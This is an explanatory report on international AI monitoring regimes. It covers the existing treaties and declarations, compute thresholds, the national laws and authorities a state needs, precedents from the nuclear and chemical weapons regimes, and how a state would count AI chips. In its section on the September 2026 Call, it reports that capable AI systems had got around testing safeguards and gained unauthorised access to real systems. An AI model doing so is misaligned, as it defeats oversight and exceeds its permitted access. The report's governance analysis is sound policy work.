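# Joining international AI monitoring regimes: what a state must be able to do and what it must share

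## What international AI monitoring is and which arrangements exist

In international AI monitoring, states work together to regularly collect information about how the most capable AI systems are developed and used. Governments want it so they can know that developers elsewhere are not taking risks, or gaining a lead, that an agreement rules out. A regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines through which states monitor an activity together, and its members are the states that have accepted its duties. Nuclear material has had such a regime for decades, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checking what governments report. AI has no known equivalent as of December 2026. The existing arrangements are a network of government testing bodies, two treaties, three political declarations and a dialogue between the United States and China, and most of these require little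 of the states that join.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, gives three reasons from the literature for monitoring AI internationally rather than leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require help from other countries. Harm from AI can cross borders. States that compete without an agreement may also neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The last reason bears most directly on monitoring, because a government cannot rely much on a rival's promise to be careful if it has no way of checking it.

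### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The models that qualify change every few months, and a treaty cannot list in advance which future models will be capable, so most proposals start from compute, which can be counted. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

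Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Ten thousand such chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class. A single chip would reach 10^21 FLOP in the same time.

Both figures are current proposals. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose an international threshold of 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. President Biden's executive order on AI set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26. On the assumptions above, a state would have to watch for a single chip running for a month under the lowest threshold, and for 100,000 chips running that long under the highest. The threshold therefore determines how much each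 member must be able to detect inside its own territory.

Compute is an attractive basis for treaty limits because it is physical, comes from few suppliers and is easy to count. It also tends to rise with capability, though this is only an observed pattern. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review their thresholds at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think reviews might be needed every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include the compute used for later refinement and use. The alternatives are not obviously better, because there is no standard measure of training data quality and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Heim and Koessler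 therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Several governments have set up institutes to run evaluations, often called AI safety or security institutes. These institutes and AI developers test models for skill at cyberattacks, deception, help with making weapons, and the ability to spread copies of themselves, among other things. Scholefield and colleagues described the field in early 2025 as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The British institute warned that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

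Test results can also be hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose argument the review summarises, says that a model which does not show a dangerous capability on a test is probably safe in that respect, but one which does is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be of no use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger before they intervene, and so wants tests convincing enough to do that. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Two states that monitor together could therefore run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether anyone has to act on it.

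A declaration is a state's formal report to a regime of what it holds or does, such as how many AI chips are in which data centres, or which training runs have passed the threshold. The national authority is the government body that gathers this information and answers to the regime for it. Monitoring can consist of declarations alone, but then the other members have to trust the declaring government. Verification means checking whether a state's statements about its compliance are true. It can use inspectors, tests on the models, or national technical means, which are tools such as satellites that a state uses to watch others without their help.

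### Signing, accepting duties and being able to perform them

The effect of signing an international agreement depends on the type of agreement. Signing a political declaration creates an expectation that the state will act, and perhaps some embarrassment if it doesn't, but no legal duty. Signing a treaty usually signals only that the state intends to join. The treaty's duties bind the state once it has ratified the treaty, meaning it has formally consented under its own constitutional procedure, and enough other states have done the same for the treaty to take effect.

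Even then, the state may be unable to do what it has promised. For example, a government might ratify a duty to declare its large data centres but have no law requiring the owners to tell it what is inside them. It would be a member in good legal standing, but its declaration would be a guess, and every other member would be relying on it.

A state can also have the ability to monitor AI before it has a duty to do so. The United Kingdom has an institute that can test frontier models, but no treaty obliges it to test anything for anyone else. Much of the world's practical capacity for AI monitoring likewise carries no duty to use it.

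### One network and two treaties

The oldest working arrangement among evaluation institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they adopted the current name, which omits the word "safety", and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presents the new name as a sign of "evolving priorities", with the science of measurement now the top priority.

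The network is voluntary. Members exchange knowledge about evaluation, try to align their methods, and have run some tests jointly. They do not owe one another declarations, test results or access to models, and a member can stop taking part without breaking any rule. The network's work still matters for monitoring, because the members of a regime must agree on how to measure a model before they can verify anything.

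China is not in NAAIMES and has put its effort into its own proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organisation, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Twelve of the founders are Asian countries and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. No country had formally announced that it would join until that day. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

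This is an agreement between governments to create an intergovernmental body, so it carries more legal weight than a communiqué. China describes the aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI, and neither press account mentions any duty to declare compute, open a data centre or submit a model for testing. The organisation may acquire monitoring functions later. For now, it matters to monitoring mostly because it gives China and 28 other states a place to discuss the subject without the United States among the named founders.

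The other treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States signed the convention at the opening, and China took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify.

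Unusually among these arrangements, the convention contains a reporting duty. Under Article 24, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and private companies. Article 26 also requires each party to have a domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. These duties loosely resemble the declarations and national authorities of a monitoring regime, but the reports cover legal protection for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not chips or training runs. Article 3 also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. That last exclusion will usually cover a frontier model in training, which the compute thresholds are meant to catch.

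### Three declarations in the autumn of 2026

Political interest rose sharply in September 2026. On the 21st, the Finnish presidency published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), endorsed by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 states and the President of the European Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China is on this first list, which the organisers left open to other leaders.

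The signatories say they are alarmed because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and report serious safety incidents to one another. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

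That last request is the closest any sizeable group of governments has come to asking for a full monitoring regime. But it is only a request to "explore", and the endorsers have not committed to anything. They also leave open who would verify what, with which powers, and whether the institution would deal with governments or directly with companies.

Some of the companies that such an institution would monitor have asked for something similar. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible.

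On 9 November, seven weeks after the Call, a smaller group signed a longer text in Paris. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The United States and China are again absent, as are Google, Meta and every Chinese developer. Only five states are on both this list and the September one (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), and together the two lists include 24 states.

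The Paris signatories go into more detail than the September appeal. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories pledge to work on sharing alerts about serious incidents, meaning events in which AI causes or nearly causes grave harm.

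These commitments are political, not legally binding, and some are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. The signatories list verification among the areas in which they want "tangible and immediate results", but none of their three main commitments provides for one state to check another. They intend competent national authorities to oversee companies, with help from outside evaluators. A signatory without such an authority would have to create one before it could meet its commitments.

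The Paris signatories also list a UN Security Council meeting on AI, held on 23 September 2026, among the earlier efforts they are building on. The Council is in principle an important forum for monitoring because its decisions can bind every UN member and the United States and China both hold permanent seats. The signatories cite the meeting as groundwork for cooperation, not as a source of duties.

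The San Francisco Declaration, which followed within a week, addresses a different problem, the safeguarding of sensitive AI technology. It is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Its signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), they will coordinate through five working groups, and the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

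*美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a machine-written summary on the Chinese finance site 金融界, gives more detail on the scope but deserves some caution. It says the "sensitive technology" that the signatories want to protect includes software, know-how, components, raw materials and manufacturing equipment as well as finished chips. It also says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days. They had apparently not signed by 25 November, when Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine partners.

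This declaration matters here because countries that make or ship the equipment behind AI chips are well placed to know where the chips go. If they pooled that knowledge, they could estimate another state's compute without its consent. It is unclear whether they will. The declaration was not designed to monitor frontier models and contains no reported duty to do so. China would also not readily accept findings about itself from a group formed to depend less on Chinese suppliers.

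### Where the United States and China stand

The United States belongs to NAAIMES, leads the San Francisco group and has signed the Council of Europe convention, but it has not joined the two declarations on frontier safety. China signed the Shanghai agreement and none of the others. The only arrangement on AI risk that both countries have certainly entered is their bilateral one.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials of the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without much visible result. Before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*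 (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with President Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

At the end of the visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American account in substance and puts the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups for keeping disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) raised the channel's weak point in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (the title uses Trump's preferred term for AI). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, so a government could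 use it to pass on a warning but would not be obliged to.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent did not mention any way to verify the agreement, and it is hard to think of one, since foreign inspectors are unlikely to gain access to the military commands where these decisions are made.

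On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. In discussing the International Criminal Court and similar bodies, they declared the principle of state consent to be "of paramount importance". Governments that hold this view will presumably also want a good deal of control over any AI inspectorate.

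Chip policy works against cooperation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. China objects to the whole approach. Science and Technology Daily called the San Francisco group an "exclusive small circle" engaged in blockading the AI supply chain. The two governments have thus joined talks about incidents while treating each other's access to compute, which a monitoring regime would count, as a matter of national rivalry. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

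The table compares the arrangements on five duties that a full monitoring regime would probably include. "Pledge" means a public promise without legal force, and "none reported" means that no such duty appears in published accounts of the arrangement. Only the Council of Europe convention has binding entries. Once the convention is in force, these apply to states that have ratified it.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Declare holdings or activities | Admit inspectors | Test models | Report incidents | Share findings |
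|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Voluntary network | No | No | Voluntary | No | Voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, signed July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Binding, but on legal measures only | No | Binding, through national rules "where appropriate" | No | Binding, "as appropriate" |
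| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political appeal | No | No; UN members to explore a body that enables verification | Requested of companies | Requested of governments | No |
| Paris Declaration | Political declaration | No; developers pledge to disclose capabilities and risks | No | Pledge | Pledge to strengthen reporting | Pledge, for non-sensitive findings |
| San Francisco Declaration | Political declaration | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
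| US–China dialogue and channel | Political agreement | None reported | None reported | None reported | Channel agreed, duties unclear | Exchange of views |

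## The laws and national authority a member needs

Suppose an AI agreement required each member to declare, every quarter, all data centres on its territory with more than 10,000 AI chips. Companies, some of them foreign, own most of these data centres, and they would not have to give the government any information until national law required it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stresses national law for a similar reason, because its inspections cover private chemical firms as well as government sites.

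The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties provide the best evidence on how to implement such a duty. Recent AI laws show which of the necessary powers governments already have.

### One duty, from treaty to report

The state first has to accept the duty in a way that binds it under its own law. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for nuclear safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, lets an agreement take effect only after the state confirms in writing that it has met its own statutory and constitutional requirements. Without such a rule, other members could rely on a commitment that the state's parliament later rejects.

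Next, the legislature makes the state's duty binding on companies. Without such a law, officials can only ask companies to cooperate, and even a willing operator may have to refuse because its contracts forbid it to reveal what its customers have installed.

The law then has to name an authority. Customs officers see a data centre's chips arrive, the grid operator sees its power connection, and a planning office has its drawings. Unless one body is responsible for combining this information, nobody in the government has all of it, and foreign officials don't know whom to call with questions. That body also needs power over companies, or it can do little more than forward whatever they choose to send.

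Collecting the data is hard. According to a legal text on the database Indian Kanoon, the chemical weapons treaty would require India to collect data continuously and within set time limits from industrial units "scattered all over the country". Large data centres are fewer and easier to find, but one company may own the building, a second the chips and a third the right to use them, so the law must specify which company reports. Otherwise each can assume that another has reported, or two can declare the same chips.

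The authority must also check the information it receives, for example by comparing an operator's figures with import records. Otherwise, the state will repeat any mistakes or lies from the company in its own declaration.

Finally, the state has to send the report on time and lawfully. States miss deadlines even in a mature regime. Of the 24 states that declared their planned 2026 activities at facilities for the most tightly controlled chemicals, three missed the October 2025 deadline, according to an OPCW status note (2026). An official who has the data but no legal permission to send it abroad faces a worse problem, since sending it could be a crime.

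### The powers the law has to contain

The chain implies five powers, and weak drafting can spoil any of them.

Registration comes first, because an authority cannot question a company it does not know exists. Developers would register when they plan a training run above the agreed threshold, and operators would register data centres before opening them. If a data centre were registered only after it opened, someone could complete a training run there before the authority knew about the site.

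The authority must then be able to compel companies to hand over records such as purchase invoices, chip serial numbers, electricity bills and logs of which customer used which machines. The law should require companies to keep these records for some years. It should also prevent a local subsidiary from refusing to produce them because its parent company holds them abroad.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. One is the itemised list of nuclear material at a facility, whose equivalent would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because it needs a central body that can compel firms to report. That may be too pessimistic, since the IAEA gets its lists from states, which use their own laws to get them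 from operators. An international AI body would not need direct power over companies if its members had it.

The third power is to enter premises, since records can agree with one another and still be false. The law should let officials visit without notice and bring foreign inspectors. The fourth power is to punish false reports, with penalties large enough to matter to companies whose data centres cost billions.

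Legislators are perhaps most likely to forget the last power, passing company data abroad. Trade secrecy, contracts and data protection law may block such transfers, so the statute has to specify which data the authority may send, to whom and for what purpose. Companies will want limits in return. The IAEA's model agreement obliges the agency to protect commercial secrets and bars it from sharing what it learns, including with other states, apart from narrow exceptions for its governing board and the staff who need the information.

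### Nuclear safeguards: the state keeps the books

Paragraph 7 of the model agreement requires each state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" under safeguards. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements. In doing so, it must make full use of the state's work and avoid needless duplication.

The model agreement also lists what the national system should include. The state needs ways to measure material and estimate the possible error. It needs procedures for investigating differences between what one site shipped and another received, for taking a physical inventory, and for checking that staff follow the accounting rules. It also needs to keep records and report to the IAEA. Much of this carries over to chips, although chips are easier to count than uranium in solution is to measure.

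An early IAEA article describes these systems as having three institutional parts: a set of regulations, a body to implement them and an organisation to ensure compliance. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to notify it promptly if their accounts suggest a loss, unauthorised use or unauthorised removal of material, even if no inspector has noticed a problem. It sets penalties for operators that fail to do so.

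According to the same IAEA article, an advisory group that met in Tokyo in 1973 held that a state's system is there to prevent diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". This limits what other members can infer from a good national authority. It can catch a company that hides chips from its government, but it offers much less protection against a government that hides chips from everyone else, perhaps with the company's help. The other members need their own checks to guard against that.

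A good national system still makes outside checking easier. The model agreement requires the IAEA to take account of the system's technical effectiveness, and a later paragraph makes that effectiveness, including the system's independence from facility operators, a factor in how much inspection a state receives. An AI regime could likewise make fewer visits to states that keep reliable accounts, which would give them a reason to spend money on the accounts.

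### Chemical weapons: having an authority and having a law

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same approach to private industry on a much larger scale. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures* reproduces in full, sets out each member's national duties. A member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. It must also set up or designate a national authority as the contact point for the OPCW and other members, tell the OPCW what laws it has passed, and protect the information it receives in confidence.

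In 2013 the members agreed on a minimum that even a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plant should have in its law. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists these seven "initial measures":

- definitions of the treaty's terms
- controls on listed chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the criminal law to citizens abroad
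- a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations
- a national authority

By 5 March 2026, nearly 29 years after the convention took effect, 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the initial measures, according to the latest official count (OPCW, 2026). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 either had no such law or had not reported one. The number of members with laws covering all the measures had risen from 107 in 2013 to 130 in July 2025. The Marshall Islands, which adopted its law in September 2025, may account for the increase since then.

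Members of the OPCW have generally found it easier to name a national authority than to give it powers. In July 2025, 192 members had an authority and only Somalia had none, but only 118 reported full legal powers for inspectors to enter facilities, and 12 more reported partial ones. Many members have no declarable plants and so have less need for detailed inspection laws, which makes the gap less alarming. But the OPCW says that some members with such plants have not reported the extra measures required of them.

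These counts are based on governments' own reports. The OPCW sent every member a questionnaire in 2025 and got 136 replies. For members that didn't reply, it generally carried over the previous year's status. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had before, apparently in part because they had lost track of their own records. Others admitted they had no full overview of their relevant laws, sometimes because ministries had not told the national authority about changes. An AI regime that asked members only whether they had a law would probably get answers of similar quality.

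The treaty's record on updates is more worrying for AI. In June 2020 the treaty extended its tightest controls to more chemicals. Five years later, 82 members had updated their laws or had no need to, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. If AI thresholds need review every year, as some proposals suggest, national laws that set a fixed FLOP threshold will soon be out of date.

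A state can draft its law so that changes to the treaty apply without a new act of parliament. Kiribati's chemical weapons act, available on the Pacific legal database PacLII, does this by defining the convention to include any amendments that "are, or will become, binding" on the country. Some constitutions may not allow a legislature to hand over lawmaking in this way, in which case the statute can let a minister update the figure by regulation.

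Syria shows how little a formally established authority may control. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's set up a new national authority in October 2025. The OPCW had already learned from experts in the old weapons programme of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and had advised the authority to leave them in place. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that its team found the cylinders gone on 27 January 2026, and that officials of the national authority said they did not know where they had gone. The next day the Syrian authorities said that the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. Inspectors who went there saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

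Syria is an extreme case. It has been through a long civil war, its former rulers deceived inspectors for years, and its new government says it lacks the money and expertise to do the job alone. But a much richer country could also have a civilian body that cannot make a military base follow its instructions. An AI authority might have full powers over commercial data centres and none over the defence ministry's. If the regime covers military compute, the law has to cover it too, and someone senior enough has to be able to enforce it.

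### What current AI laws allow

Governments wrote the main AI laws for domestic purposes, so these laws supply only some of the powers a monitoring regime would need. They also focus on developers, and none of the five discussed here appears to require a data centre to register its chips.

The EU's AI Act ties registration most closely to compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the duty also depends on the company's size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 also applies its heaviest duties to developers of that size, but it relies on published safety frameworks and on summaries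 of risk assessments that companies send to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The EU also has the strongest powers to obtain information. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to examine a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could do part of a national authority's checking if the authority is allowed to see their working papers as well as their conclusions.

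South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is unusual in letting officials enter a company's premises. If the science ministry suspects a breach, it can order the company to hand over material and send staff to examine its books and documents. Neither the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 has an equivalent power. But Korean penalties are small, with administrative fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its law specifically prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All of these laws also cover incidents or safety risks in some form, but reporting an incident is a separate duty from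 declaring what a state holds.

Existing laws are weakest on sending data abroad. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an agreement that protects it. The provision does not mention an international inspectorate, so even the EU, which has the fullest powers of the five, would probably need an amendment or a separate legal basis before it could send the contents of a developer's files to a monitoring body. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

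### When the powers lie with regions

A federal government can sign a treaty on a subject that only its provinces or states have the power to regulate. In Canada, the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for one national authority, and criminal law is a federal matter, which makes a national ban on weapons fairly easy to defend. But much of the regulation of property, local business and electricity belongs to the provinces. In the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, the court that then heard Canada's final appeals held that signing a treaty gives the federal parliament no extra power over provincial subjects. A ban on certain training runs might therefore be upheld as criminal law, while a detailed register of data centres could be challenged in court.

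The US federal government has more freedom to legislate. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a treaty by legislating on a subject otherwise left to the states. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the federal chemical weapons statute to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox, because the statute did not make clear that Congress meant to take over ordinary local crime. A federal AI statute would therefore need to state explicitly which companies and sites it covers. It would also need federal staff or willing states to carry it out, because Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. The work that California, New York and Illinois are now doing would not automatically become an American contribution to a regime.

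EU countries have the opposite difficulty. The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so France or the Netherlands could not promise by itself to use those powers. Nuclear safeguards already allow for this. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* refers to "State or regional authorities", and an AI treaty could likewise let a regional body make declarations on behalf of its members. Where no such body exists, a federal government could agree a common reporting form with its regions before it ratifies. If a region then refuses to take part, the government should tell the regime's other members that its declaration is incomplete.

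### A small authority for a state that only hosts data centres

Most states have no frontier developer, and many of them would never need an AI Office. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* applies the same logic to chemicals. Every member needs criminal law and a national authority, while other measures depend on the size of its industry and its security situation. The table is an untested illustration for a country with six large data centres and no company that trains frontier models.

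| Post | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | Signs declarations, deals with ministries and the regime |
| Lawyer | 1 | Issues orders to companies, pursues penalties, clears data for sending abroad |
| Data-centre engineers | 2 | Visit sites, check equipment against reports, escort foreign inspectors |
| Records analysts | 2 | Keep the register, compare company reports with customs and power data, draft declarations |
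| Information security officer | 1 | Controls access to company and foreign data |
| Incident and liaison officer | 1 | Receives warnings and passes them on, with night cover from the cyber-security agency |

Two visits a year to each of the six sites make 12 visits. If each visit takes two engineers five days, including preparation and the written report, the visits use 120 of the roughly 440 working days that two people have in a year. They would spend the rest following up discrepancies, learning about new hardware and receiving inspectors. Escorting inspectors can be a large job in itself. For the nuclear arms treaties with Moscow, the United States had a separate On-Site Inspection Agency, which trained American inspectors and escorted Russian ones (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

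These eight people could work inside an existing regulator for telecoms, energy or nuclear safety, which would already have lawyers and secure offices. They should not work inside the agency that attracts data-centre investment, because its success depends on keeping the operators happy. For testing models, the country could borrow experts from another state's evaluation institute. The obvious weakness is that losing one engineer to a better-paid job with an operator would halve the inspection capacity. Chemical weapons authorities report that limited staff, high turnover and poor record-keeping make it hard for them even to describe their own laws.

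Such a country needs little or no law to join the voluntary arrangements that exist today. It trains no frontier models, the minister can telephone the managers of its six sites, and the cloud companies that run those sites may already answer to regulators in their home countries. It can share its views on evaluation or sign a political declaration without legislating first.

A minister's telephone call to a data centre operator is no longer enough once other members rely on the country's declarations. A developer elsewhere can rent the country's chips remotely, and would have most reason to do so if its own government were watching closely. If the operator declines to name a customer, the minister has no power to compel an answer. The operator's home regulator may have no authority over a foreign site, or may not want to share what it knows. And if the operator gives a false figure, the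 host country has no offence to charge it with.

The objection is stronger for a country that also has no large data centres, but a declaration of "none" is only credible if the government can check it. The chemical weapons treaty's seven initial measures apply even to members with nothing to declare. For AI, a few pages of law would probably be enough: a duty to register before opening a data centre above the agreed size, a named official who can demand records and enter the site, a penalty for lying, and permission to send the information abroad.

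## Counting AI chips and data centres and declaring them

Once it has those powers, a national authority can start counting chips and data centres. Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute, and a regime could in principle monitor any of these, or the people who work with them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that compute is the easiest to govern. A state can hardly prove that it has not copied a dataset. Algorithms are closely guarded secrets, and tracking them would mean tracking everyone who knows them. Chips are easier to track. Almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

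Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, but a register that included them would have to cover hardware in private homes. For now, most of the proposals discussed here count only specialised AI chips and accept the gap this leaves.

### Choosing what to count

The FLOP thresholds described earlier apply to training runs. A register of hardware needs a different threshold, usually based on the computing power in one place. Researchers tend to measure this in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations a second, whichever chips supply it.

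Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only four set compute thresholds. Two would start licensing at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The lowest threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty that would begin monitoring at 16 H100s.

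A lower threshold brings in many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100. These figures include data centres with no AI chips and predate much of the recent building boom. By this estimate, a regime that lowered its threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would have to check at least seven times as many sites, and perhaps 90 times as many.

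A threshold for single sites can be evaded, because a developer can train one model across several data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips that jointly carry out a large run, and they advise governments to track chips rather than buildings. A state could do this by adding up each owner's chips across all sites and applying the threshold to that total as well as to each site.

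### Building the declaration

The authority would draw up a list of likely sites from other agencies' records, then use its legal powers to make operators supply any missing information. For each site it needs the chips' models, serial numbers and status (running, spare, failed or in transit), along with the owner, operator and main customers.

A chip's model matters because chips differ widely in computing power. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Counting each TPU as one H100 would understate their power by more than half. The register should also include chips sold only for running trained AI models. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, which MIRI also published, says such chips would probably be inefficient for training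 but that a determined state might use them anyway.

A declaration of AI chips needs separate columns for owners and users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from cloud companies. A list of owners alone would therefore leave out two of the leading developers.

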